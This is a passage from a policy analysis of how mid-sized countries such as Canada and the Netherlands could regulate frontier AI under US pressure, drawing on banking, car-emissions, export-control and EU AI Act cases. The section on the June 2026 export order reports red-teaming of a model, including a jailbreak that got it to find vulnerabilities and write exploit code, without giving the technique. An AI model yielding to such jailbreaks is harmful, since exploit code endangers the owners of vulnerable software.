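Many in the industry think even a small burden could matter, because the leading laboratories can move easily. Their main assets are a few hundred researchers and rented computers, and rivals abroad would take both at once. Losing a few of the best people may also hurt a country more than their number suggests, since others want to work with them. OpenAI made this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The stem cell evidence partly supports the argument, since the scientists with the most to lose were also the most mobile.

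Compliance costs seem unlikely to decide where companies develop frontier AI, because other costs are much larger. On the figures used earlier for South Korea, an Nvidia H100 chip manages about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in a long training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. Suppose the law requires a safety team of 20 people at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. A site where computing is 10 percent cheaper would save $14 million on that run, more than the team costs in a year. Companies also spend heavily on researchers, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered individual researchers more than $100 million.

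Where frontier work happens therefore depends mostly on pay, computing power and capital. About three quarters of the capacity in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI could identify in 2025 was in the United States. A Canadian laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model would first need chips and money, and would probably get both from American companies.

The GDPR gives a rough idea of how bad the damage could be. In the 2018 study by Jia and colleagues, European deals were 17.6 percent fewer and 39.6 percent smaller on average, which together would halve the money raised. If a Canadian safety law did the same to AI investment, Canada would lose about $1.45 billion a year on its 2024 figures. It would have needed another $5.5 billion to match the American rate of investment, so that loss would widen the existing gap by only about a quarter. The actual loss should also be far smaller.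 In the 2025 study by Jia and colleagues, which used more data, the value of American-led deals fell by only 13 percent. The GDPR also applied to nearly every start-up that held personal data, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would currently apply to no Canadian company.

Regulating the training of AI could still drive away a laboratory such as Google DeepMind. Regulating only its sale would give the laboratory no reason to move, but may still reduce investment in the country. The GDPR also applied to companies selling in Europe wherever they were based, and European start-ups lost investment anyway, because young companies sell at home first and American investors found it easier to back a company elsewhere than to work out what the law meant.

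Jia and colleagues conclude from this that a country that depends on foreign investors loses most from a strict rule, while one that exports capital may gain when others adopt one. They compare the result to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each government may prefer lax rules even if all of them would be better off with strict ones. This is a serious worry for privacy law, which applies to every small company. A high threshold for frontier AI avoids most of the problem, as long as investors believe the threshold will stay high. A start-up's backers care about what the company will be in five years, and they may fear that a later government will lower the threshold or that the company will grow large enough to be covered.

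How the law is written matters as much as how strict it is. If Parliament put the threshold and the duties in the law itself, investors could see immediately that it covered almost none of their companies. Leaving these details to later regulations, as Canada's AI bill did with the definition of a high-impact system, would recreate the uncertainty that seems to have deterred American investors from Europe in 2018.

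## Canadian banks and cars beside looser American rules

Europe's privacy law put off some American investors, but Canada's banking rules have had no such effect on its banks. The government has capped their borrowing since the early 1980s, and they have stayed very profitable. Canada has found cars harder to regulate. In 2023 it ordered carmakers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles. By August 2026 the United States had abolished its greenhouse gas rules for cars and put tariffs on Canadian cars, and Canada had proposed repealing its order.

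### What Canada asked of its banks

A bank lends out mostly other people's money. Its *leverage* is its assets divided by its capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses. A bank with a leverage of 20 has no capital left if it loses 5 percent of its assets, and a bank with a leverage of 40 has none left if it loses 2.5 percent.

Canada's large banks held assets averaging about 40 times their capital in 1980, when their regulator gained the power to limit that ratio. The limit was 30 from 1982 and 20 from 1991. From 2000 a bank with a good record could apply for a limit of up to 23, and five of the six largest banks got a higher limit. A bank that broke its higher limit would lose it and have to stay under the lower one for at least a year, so banks kept some distance below their limits (Crawford, Graham and Bordeleau 2009, *Regulatory Constraints on Leverage*).

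The leverage limit deliberately ignores how risky a bank's assets look. Most countries relied on the international Basel rules, which give each asset a risk weight and require capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted total. Suppose a bank held $1 billion of highly rated mortgage securities with a weight of 20 percent. The Basel rules would have required $16 million of capital (8 percent of $200 million), which allows leverage above 60. A leverage limit of 20 would have required $50 million. Many of the ratings on such securities proved badly wrong in 2007.

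The United States had a similar limit for commercial banks but none for investment banks such as Lehman Brothers. In 2004 the American securities regulator let the five largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Their leverage rose steeply from that year, though economists still argue about how much the change contributed. Canada had no large independent investment banks left, because its commercial banks had bought them after Ottawa allowed it in the 1980s. Canada was looser on this point, since Congress kept the two kinds of bank mostly apart until 1999, but the purchases put Canadian investment banking under the same regulator and limit as ordinary lending.

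Canada was also stricter about mortgages. A federally regulated lender must have insurance on any mortgage worth more than 80 percent of the home, and most of that insurance comes from a state company, the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation. American lenders had no such general requirement, and many resold loans whose borrowers could not repay them. However, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, points out that Ottawa loosened some of its mortgage rules in 2006 and reversed course after the American crash.

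Ownership was the one area where the United States objected directly. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, bought a small Canadian bank in 1963. Canada responded in 1967 by limiting any single shareholder to 10 percent of a bank, despite American diplomatic protests. The free trade agreement of 1988 exempted Americans from a separate cap on foreigners' combined holdings but kept the limit on single shareholders. Canada has since raised that limit to 20 percent of voting shares for the largest banks.

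In 1998 four of Canada's biggest banks proposed two mergers, Royal Bank with Bank of Montreal and CIBC with Toronto-Dominion. They argued that they needed to be larger to compete with the big American banks, which were also merging that year. The finance minister, Paul Martin, refused both mergers in December. He said they would concentrate too much economic power, reduce competition and leave the government with fewer options if one of the merged banks got into trouble.

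### How they came through 2008

*Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Arjani and Paulin, 2013) covers 78 banks from 20 countries, each with at least $100 billion in assets. Half of them went bankrupt, sold themselves to a rival, or needed nationalisation or government capital in 2008 and 2009, but none of the six Canadian banks did. Those six wrote down about $47 billion between 2007 and 2009, around 3 percent of banking losses worldwide.

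Canadian banks did receive public help, as cash rather than capital. The government offered to buy up to C$125 billion of their insured mortgages and bought about C$70 billion, while the central bank lent to them for up to a year at a time. David Macdonald, an economist at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, later estimated that total support peaked at C$114 billion, including loans from the US Federal Reserve. The government took on little new risk by buying the mortgages, because it already backed the insurance on them, but the purchases gave the banks long-term funding when private lenders were offering very little.

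Arjani and Paulin do not count this help as a bailout, though they accept that it may have kept some banks out of trouble. One of them worked for Canada's bank regulator and the other for its central bank, so they were partly assessing their own institutions. Still, a bank that needs cash but holds sound mortgages is in a much better position than one that has lost its capital.

### Leverage, deposits and concentration

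The leverage limit may explain part of this record, but a limit was not enough by itself. Crawford and colleagues find that between late 2003 and late 2007 the ratio of assets to shareholders' equity rose by 1.2 in Canada, 7.0 in Britain and 8.1 at the American investment banks. It fell by 0.3 at American commercial banks, which also had a limit, yet several of them needed rescuing. Some of them had moved risky assets into separate vehicles that the American limit did not cover.

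Arjani and Paulin compared the banks' accounts from the end of 2006, before the crisis. The middle column excludes Canadian and Australian banks.

| End of 2006, averages | Canadian banks | Other banks that needed no bailout | Bailed-out banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term borrowing, share of funding | 18% | 21% | 35% |
| Trading profit, share of revenue | 12% | 10% | 20% |
| Assets divided by equity | 21.4 | 21.7 | 24.3 |
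| Main Basel capital ratio | 10.4% | 8.5% | 8.4% |

The first two rows clearly separate the banks that failed from those that didn't, while leverage and the capital ratio do not, although the leverage figures omit what banks kept off their balance sheets. *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (Huang and Ratnovski, 2009), an International Monetary Fund study, also singles out funding. In a passage quoted in Investing Daily's *On Deposits*, it calls funding the "key determinant" of Canadian resilience and describes the banks' capital as not exceptionally strong. Canadian banks got most of their money from ordinary depositors, who rarely withdraw it all at once, whereas Lehman Brothers depended on lenders who could refuse to renew a loan the next morning.

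Those deposits were partly a result of the industry's structure. The economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff argued in *Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008?* (2011) that the difference between Canadian and American banking goes back to the nineteenth century. Canada's constitution gave banking to the federal government, which chartered a few large banks with branches across the country and later put them under one regulator. American states protected small local banks, and finance came to be split among many kinds of institutions and regulators, with some of the riskiest business outside the banks.

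Concentration can't be the whole explanation, because Britain, Switzerland and Ireland also had a few dominant banks and had to rescue some of them. How much a bank has to lose may matter more. Arjani and Paulin estimate that the big Canadian banks earned returns of 25 to 30 percent on equity in their domestic retail and commercial business, and a bank with profits like that has less reason to gamble. Canadian customers paid for some of this safety through limited competition. Canada's refusal to allow the 1998 bank mergers may also have helped, though nobody can test this. CIBC later lost billions on American mortgage securities, and its proposed merger with Toronto-Dominion would have exposed that bank's depositors to the same losses.

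Nobody can say how much any single rule contributed to the outcome. But the rules survived, and that matters more to a government that fears looser rules next door. Canada kept its leverage limit for three decades, then replaced it in 2015 with an international standard that other countries had adopted after the crisis. Banks could not easily avoid the limit, because a lender needs a Canadian licence to take Canadians' savings and can't escape that requirement by moving to the United States. CUSMA's chapter on financial services also lets governments take measures to protect depositors and the stability of the financial system.

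Some activity did escape bank regulation through trusts set up outside the banks, which sold short-term notes backed by mortgages and other loans. The market for these notes froze in August 2007 with about C$32 billion outstanding. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Financial Reform in Canada*, the banks had enough cash and capital to take back the assets in their own trusts. The independent trusts did not, and their investors waited more than a year for a settlement.

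### How much lending came back in Britain

A British episode shows how large such leakage usually is, which the Canadian one does not. From 1998 to 2007 Britain's financial regulator set each bank its own minimum capital requirement, from 8 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets, and changed these minimums over time. The requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not cover branches of foreign banks, which lent to the same British firms but answered to their home regulators, who usually set a minimum of 8 percent.

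Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. The regulator based each bank's capital requirement mainly on its organisation and procedures, and hardly on its loans' recent performance, so a change in the requirement was unlikely to be a response to the lending that the study measures. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending to businesses grew 5.7 to 8 percentage points less than it otherwise would have.

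Aiyar and colleagues then matched each foreign branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. For every 1 percent by which tighter requirements reduced those banks' lending, the branch increased its own by about 3 percent. That sounds as if the branches more than made up for the loss, but they were much smaller. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion and the average branch £630 million. Multiplying by the number of each gives

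- regulated banks: 104 × £9.5 billion = £988 billion, so a 1 percent cut removes £9.9 billion
- foreign branches: 173 × £0.63 billion = £109 billion, so a 3 percent rise adds £3.3 billion

The branches therefore replaced about a third of the lost lending (32.9 percent in the study, or 33.1 percent using the rounded figures above). The six versions of the estimate range from 2.7 to 3.3 percent, which puts leakage between 30 and 36 percent before allowing for statistical error.

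The 3 percent estimate is rough. It counts every branch equally, so the true leakage was smaller if large branches responded less. Aiyar and colleagues think it was probably larger, because firms could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds. The study also leaves out lending to households, more than 99 percent of which came from 15 banks. Foreign branches did almost none of it, so a rule on mortgages would probably leak much less.

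Two thirds of the rule's effect remained even though unregulated lenders operated nearby. Regulators have since found a partial remedy called reciprocity. Under the later Basel rules, when one country raises a particular capital buffer for loans to its own residents, other countries make their banks hold the same buffer on loans there. The host country's rule then reaches foreign branches through their home regulators, but only if those regulators agree.

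### Copying American car standards

Canada first limited greenhouse gases from new cars in 2010, starting with 2011 models. Each company has to meet an average across everything it sells in a year, so it can offset a pickup with a small car. Canada wanted the same standards as the United States, and its regulations referred to the American ones instead of reprinting them, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. Canada's reference followed the American text as it changed, whereas a static reference would have kept the text as it stood on a given day.

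This saved officials a lot of work and let carmakers use one set of tests for both countries. It also let the American government change Canadian law. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut the improvement it required of new cars from about 5 percent a year to 1.5 percent, and the Canadian standard fell too, without a Canadian minister having to sign anything. Late in 2021 the Biden administration tightened the American standard, and Canada's rose again.

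Canada had looked for another partner, and in June 2019 it signed an agreement with California to cooperate on clean cars and fuels. California and the states that followed its stricter limits bought about a third of America's new cars. Together with Canada, they would have made up roughly two fifths of the two countries' combined market, enough for carmakers to take seriously. But the agreement was not binding, and Canada's regulations continued to refer to the US federal rules.

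California was also a vulnerable partner. The Trump administration withdrew its permission to set its own limits for cars in 2019. That autumn it also sued California over an agreement linking the state's carbon market with Quebec's, arguing that a state could not make such deals with foreign governments. A federal judge rejected that argument in 2020, and President Biden later restored the permission. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled it for California's electric car mandate. A mid-sized country that ties its AI law to a state's runs the same risk of the federal government overriding the state.

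### The electric car mandate

In December 2023 Canada required electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles to make up at least 20 percent of the 2026 model-year vehicles each company offered for sale, rising to 60 percent by 2030 and 100 percent by 2035. Companies that fell short could buy credits from others or earn some by paying for charging stations. The United States had no equivalent federal rule.

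The rule depended on buyers as well as carmakers. The federal purchase subsidy ended in March 2025, and electric cars fell from 14 percent of sales in 2024 to 9 percent in 2025. In April 2025 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on the non-American content of Canadian-made cars. More than 90 percent of the vehicles built in Canada go to American buyers, and the industry employs over 125,000 people directly, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Passenger Automobile and Light Truck Greenhouse Gas Emission Regulations* (2026).

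Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended the 2026 target in September 2025 and ordered a review. Most manufacturers told officials they preferred emission limits to a sales quota. Companies that import only electric cars wanted to keep the quota, though some thought 100 percent by 2035 was too high. In February 2026 Carney announced that he would scrap the quota. The Government of Canada (2026) instead promised stronger emission standards for model years 2027 to 2032, with a goal of 75 percent electric sales by 2035 and 90 percent by 2040.

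Thirteen days later the American Environmental Protection Agency published the repeal of all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Canada's regulations referred to rules that would cease to exist in April. The August proposal would therefore repeal the sales mandate and make every reference static, fixed to the American text as it read before the American repeal. Public comments closed on 29 October, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *Ottawa moves to repeal EV mandate as auto industry welcomes shift* (2026).

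The government estimates that repealing the mandate would cause a net loss of about C$90 billion over 25 years. Buyers would save C$57.6 billion on cars and home chargers but spend C$53.8 billion more on fuel, and the extra 326 million tonnes of emissions would do C$94.2 billion of damage worldwide. New standards that met the 2035 and 2040 goals would avoid about 145 million tonnes, less than half of those emissions. The estimate puts no value on the car industry jobs that the mandate might have endangered, which were the government's main reason for repealing it.

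American policy was only part of the cause. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the mandate looked vulnerable once Washington cut its support for electric cars. But it also called the decision another retreat on climate, after Carney dropped clean electricity regulations and an emissions cap on oil and gas. Carmakers would probably have fought the mandate under any American president. The tariffs made them much harder to refuse, because carmakers whose factories were already losing American orders could present any Canadian rule as one burden too many.

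Canada has not matched the American repeal, though. If the static references take effect, its emissions limits will stay at the 2026 level while the United States has none. Carmakers can accept this difference because they have already designed cars that comply.

### Is a frontier model more like a bank or a car?

A Canadian rule on training AI models would be even harder to keep than the electric car mandate. Canada buys about a tenth of the new cars sold in Canada and the United States, but a country of its size might provide only 3 percent of a frontier developer's worldwide sales. A carmaker can also meet a Canadian average for the cars it sells by sending more hybrids north, without redesigning anything, whereas a developer sells the same trained model everywhere.

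An American tariff on AI would do Canada little harm, unlike a tariff on cars, because no Canadian town depends on exporting frontier models to the United States. Washington could still retaliate against other goods.

Regulating local use of a model is much closer to regulating banking, because a bank that approves loans with an American model still needs its Canadian licence. From May 2027, a new guideline from the banking regulator will require federally regulated banks and insurers to test, document and monitor the models they rely on, including AI. If a developer won't supply the information a bank needs to do this, the bank has a reason to buy from someone else. No change in American law would remove these duties, and the United States would struggle to present them as discrimination against its companies.

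Selling a model to Canadians falls between the two. It is closest to running a foreign bank branch in London, because the developer serves local customers without a local licence, under whatever rules its home government sets. If Canada put safety duties only on developers based in Canada, leakage could be far above a third, because foreign branches replaced a third of the lost lending with only about a tenth of the market, and American developers already have most of Canada's. A duty on everyone who sells in Canada avoids this problem, as long as Canada can enforce it abroad. Reciprocity is not available, because no American regulator has safety duties of its own to extend to Canadian customers.

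Canada could instead license AI developers as it licenses banks, and require them to set up a Canadian subsidiary. But CUSMA generally bars a country from making a local office a condition of selling services across the border, and its exception for financial regulation has no equivalent for AI. Canada would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which are harder to use.

Borrowing another government's text, for example by adopting the duties in California's SB 53 by reference, takes less work at first. If the reference followed the Californian text as it changed, the Canadian duty would disappear as soon as Congress overrode SB 53. A static reference would survive but go out of date as models improved, and Canada would then need its own experts to revise the rule. Its car regulators are in that position now. By August they had frozen the old American standards on paper but had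 not yet proposed the Canadian standards meant to replace them.

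## The American order that cut foreigners off from two AI models, June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreigners off its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had less warning than Canadian officials, who had about two months' notice before the American car standards they relied on disappeared. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Congress had passed no AI safety law, but the department didn't need one because it used export controls.

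### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, whose filters caught requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer filters and was only for members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by then.

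Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, then found a narrower trick that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

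The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the trick as helping to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It adds that no frontier developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

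Anthropic's account of the flaw is better documented. The company later tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could keep from foreigners. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others could easily repeat them. It accepted, however, that Fable's filters should have caught the trick.

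Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted in March for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But officials were evidently worried about more than one company, since two weeks later OpenAI also limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

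### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office, tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

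According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously justifies a ban on Canadians, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

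It is also unclear whether a person who types a question into a model has received an export. The user gets an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

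The government's best reply is that access could transfer some of the technology itself through *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In response, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to the laborious work of reconstructing source code from a finished program. Although engineers can do this, the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export of its source code.

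Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Anthropic negotiated instead and got its models back a week after Legion filed. A foreign government that objected to the order would have had to rely on diplomacy.

### How access came back

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Members of Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
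| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Anyone, with a stricter filter | The approved American organisations, with foreign members still waiting |

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, but reserved the right to impose them again.

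*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Users everywhere got this change, although only one government had asked for it. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

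A second cut-off would be easier to carry out. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer notes. In June the order took the models away from Americans too, and their complaints gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. If companies can sort users by nationality, a future order could affect only foreigners, who have no vote or representative in Congress.

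BIS has not published a general rule on foreign access to models. In November it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean one. This affects any country that hopes to build its own models to avoid depending on American ones, since it would still need American chips.

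### What other governments asked for

The order also took Mythos away from allied governments. Australia's signals intelligence agency had gained access about two weeks earlier, and Canada's cyber defence agency also had access. At the start of July, Australian agencies were still waiting to regain access, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos*.

Prime Minister Mark Carney responded on 14 June, during a visit to Ireland. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). He called for countries to diversify, and compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks before the 2008 crisis, which he dealt with as governor of the Bank of Canada.

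Using several suppliers helps if one fails, but in June the new models of two American developers were off limits or restricted at the same time. A hospital that had signed with both Anthropic and OpenAI would have kept access to their older models but not their newest ones. Only non-American suppliers were beyond the US government's control, and their models were months behind the frontier.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Lutnick and officials from several countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal*. President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks (Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026)). In his letter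 nine days after the summit, Lutnick used "trusted partners" for a list of American organisations.

Others called for "sovereign AI". Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, told governments to choose between sovereign AI and digital serfdom. He may be right about the risk, even though he sells sovereign AI, but a weaker local model would not have replaced Mythos for the agencies that lost it.

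### A guarantee in a trade agreement

Michael Geist wants Ottawa to seek access through trade talks. In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, he argues that Canada cannot outspend the American companies and that many organisations cannot rely on open models alone. He proposes using the CUSMA negotiations to secure a promise that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones and will not be excluded by nationality. If Washington refuses, he thinks Canada should at least get a place ahead of other allies. The two countries already share intelligence and defend the continent's airspace together, and Geist thinks shutting Canada out would weaken both.

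This request is sensible, and Washington might grant it because it would give up little. But each country largely interprets CUSMA's security clause for itself, and Lutnick justified the June order on national security grounds. A promise of access that left the clause unchanged would therefore not protect Canada from another such order. Canada would need to negotiate a narrower clause for AI models or an automatic protection, such as a list of Canadian agencies that keep access during any future order.

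The Americans would also want something in return, perhaps the AI annex that CCIA has proposed. Canada could end up with a right to use frontier models but a weaker right to inspect them.

### What the order changes for a regulator

Until June 2026, a government considering an AI safety law mostly had to worry about whether developers would leave. It now also has to consider whether the US government will let them keep offering their models there. Fable was unavailable in Canada for 18 days in June, so a Canadian regulator had no access to restrict. The developer's first concern was to satisfy the Commerce Department, and any Canadian conditions would have had to wait.

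The order's definition of a foreigner also covered the British testers who had examined Fable before its launch, so they needed a licence to look at it again. A country whose safety policy depends on testing American models can therefore lose both access to a model and the ability to check it.

Trump's arrangement of 2 June also changes the order in which governments see a new model, by giving American officials up to 30 days with it first. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary this is, since Commerce can impose export controls overnight. A mid-sized country that wanted its own 30 days would have to run them at the same time, if Washington tolerated that, or afterwards, while its citizens waited.

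Some invented numbers show how much a government should worry. Suppose people in the hypothetical country of the first section get $3.6 billion of value a year from the developer's models, three times what they pay. Losing them for 18 days would cost

$3.6 billion × 18/365 ≈ $178 million

if there were no substitute. If older models do nine tenths of the work, the loss is about $18 million. A safety law that raised the chance of such a cut-off by ten percentage points would therefore have an expected cost of only $1.8 million.

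A long cut-off from every American developer would be much worse than a repeat of June. If the country gets $18 billion of value a year from those developers and open-weight models could replace half of it, a year-long cut-off would cost $9 billion. A law that raised the chance of that by one percentage point would have an expected cost of $90 million, fifty times the figure for a repeat of June. The risk of another June is therefore a weak argument against a safety law, and the case for caution depends on a much rarer event whose probability nobody can estimate well.

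### The dispute over leverage

Anton Leicht, who writes about the AI policy of middle powers, thinks safety advocates in these countries have chosen the wrong goal. His essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that they cannot change how American and Chinese companies build models. If a foreign rule became expensive, a developer would ask the US government for help. Such rules used to pass because few politicians paid attention to them, which is no longer the case. He says trying also does harm, because Americans come to see AI safety as a foreign attempt to govern them, and ministers at home come to see safety advocates as people who would use the country's influence for everyone else's benefit.

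He wants advocates to work on the effects of AI use in their own countries. That means defences against AI-assisted crime and attacks, help for workers whose income might move to American companies, and a national strategy that takes advanced AI seriously.

The June order supports part of this argument. Washington imposed a safety requirement on a frontier developer within three weeks, while six other G7 governments were asking for admission. But Leicht's essay is less convincing on testing before sale. He treats conditions of market entry as rules on development, on the grounds that a developer won't build a separate model for one country. A developer can let officials test a model without building a separate one, and Anthropic added its new filter to Fable without changing the underlying model.

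In another essay, on importing AI, Leicht urges middle powers to use their strong positions in the supply chain to win "compute for access" deals, in which a country hosts data centres and developers guarantee it supply. He thinks a complete cut-off would be an extreme step for an exporter because it would ruin its credibility for a long time. June's cut-off was brief and partial, and Fable's customers came back, so an exporter can evidently impose a limited one without such lasting damage.

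The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to use leverage for. Chatham House lists similar assets in its work on sovereign AI. The United Arab Emirates traded energy, capital and its location for American models and data centres, and the Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. The Emirates bargained for access, and the deal put no safety conditions on the developers.

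Governments would find it harder to bargain with research talent. American laboratories depend on foreigners, and Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix Fable. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff in his second letter. But their home governments cannot call them back, because they live in the United States and work for an American company.

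Data centre sites give a government some influence before construction starts. Meta's planned centre in Alberta would cost C$13 billion, or a little over US$9 billion. That is about an eighth of the roughly US$72 billion Meta spent on capital projects in 2025, and the company would spread it over several years. If Canada attached expensive conditions, Meta could build in Texas instead. Once the centre is running, Canada could in theory threaten its power supply, but doing so would scare off other investors.

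### The Dutch machines

The Netherlands has the strongest position of any mid-sized country. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and every leading AI chip depends on them. In 2024 ASML booked sales of 44 EUV machines for €8.3 billion. Nvidia, whose chips other companies make on those machines, sold about $115 billion of data centre products in roughly the same period, about thirteen times as much. On those figures, the Dutch could do enormous damage at a modest price, since ASML's EUV sales equal about 0.7 percent of Dutch national income.

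An embargo would work slowly, however. ASML delivered roughly 250 EUV machines between 2018 and 2024, and those would keep running, so stopping a year's deliveries would slow growth in chip production without reducing current output. Refusing spare parts and repairs would hurt sooner. But most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would be hurt first, and American AI companies later, through shortages and higher prices.

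Washington could also retaliate in kind. ASML makes important parts of the EUV light source in San Diego, through an American company it bought in 2013. An "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received could stop those parts from leaving the United States, and ASML cannot finish an EUV machine without them. Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal". That fairly describes a full Dutch embargo, which would put the Netherlands' most valuable company at risk. South Korea's memory makers would face a similar problem.

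So far the United States has put pressure on the Netherlands, rather than the reverse. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying, and in 2023 it restricted some older machines as well. These were real concessions, since China still bought more than a third of what ASML sold in 2024.

They also suggest more usable leverage. The Dutch could not credibly threaten to stop the world's chip production over a 30-day safety test in one country. But Washington has asked The Hague for help with its China controls several times, and will probably ask again as the older machines improve. Each time, the Dutch could ask for something of similar size in return, such as guaranteed access for their cyber defenders during an export order, or the results of American tests on new models. The Americans could refuse and try to bind ASML directly, because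 their export rules also claim authority over foreign products made with American technology. But that would start a public fight with an ally whose engineers they need, and handing over a test report would be easier.

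## Pooled rules: the EU AI Act, the global minimum tax and the proposed Technology Stability Board

The Netherlands can bargain with Washington over chip machines, but it writes its rules for frontier models jointly with the 26 other members of the European Union. A country would need to account for a tenth of a developer's sales to delay a model worldwide. Germany, the largest member, produces only about 4 percent of the world's output, while the whole EU produces about 17 percent. Governments have also pooled rules without forming a union. More than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax for multinational companies, though the United States later refused to apply it. Canada now wants an international board to test AI models before release.

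### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, explain it to companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU, must also test those models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and hacking. The law presumes systemic risk above a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the thresholds in California and South Korea. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below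 the threshold that it considers dangerous.

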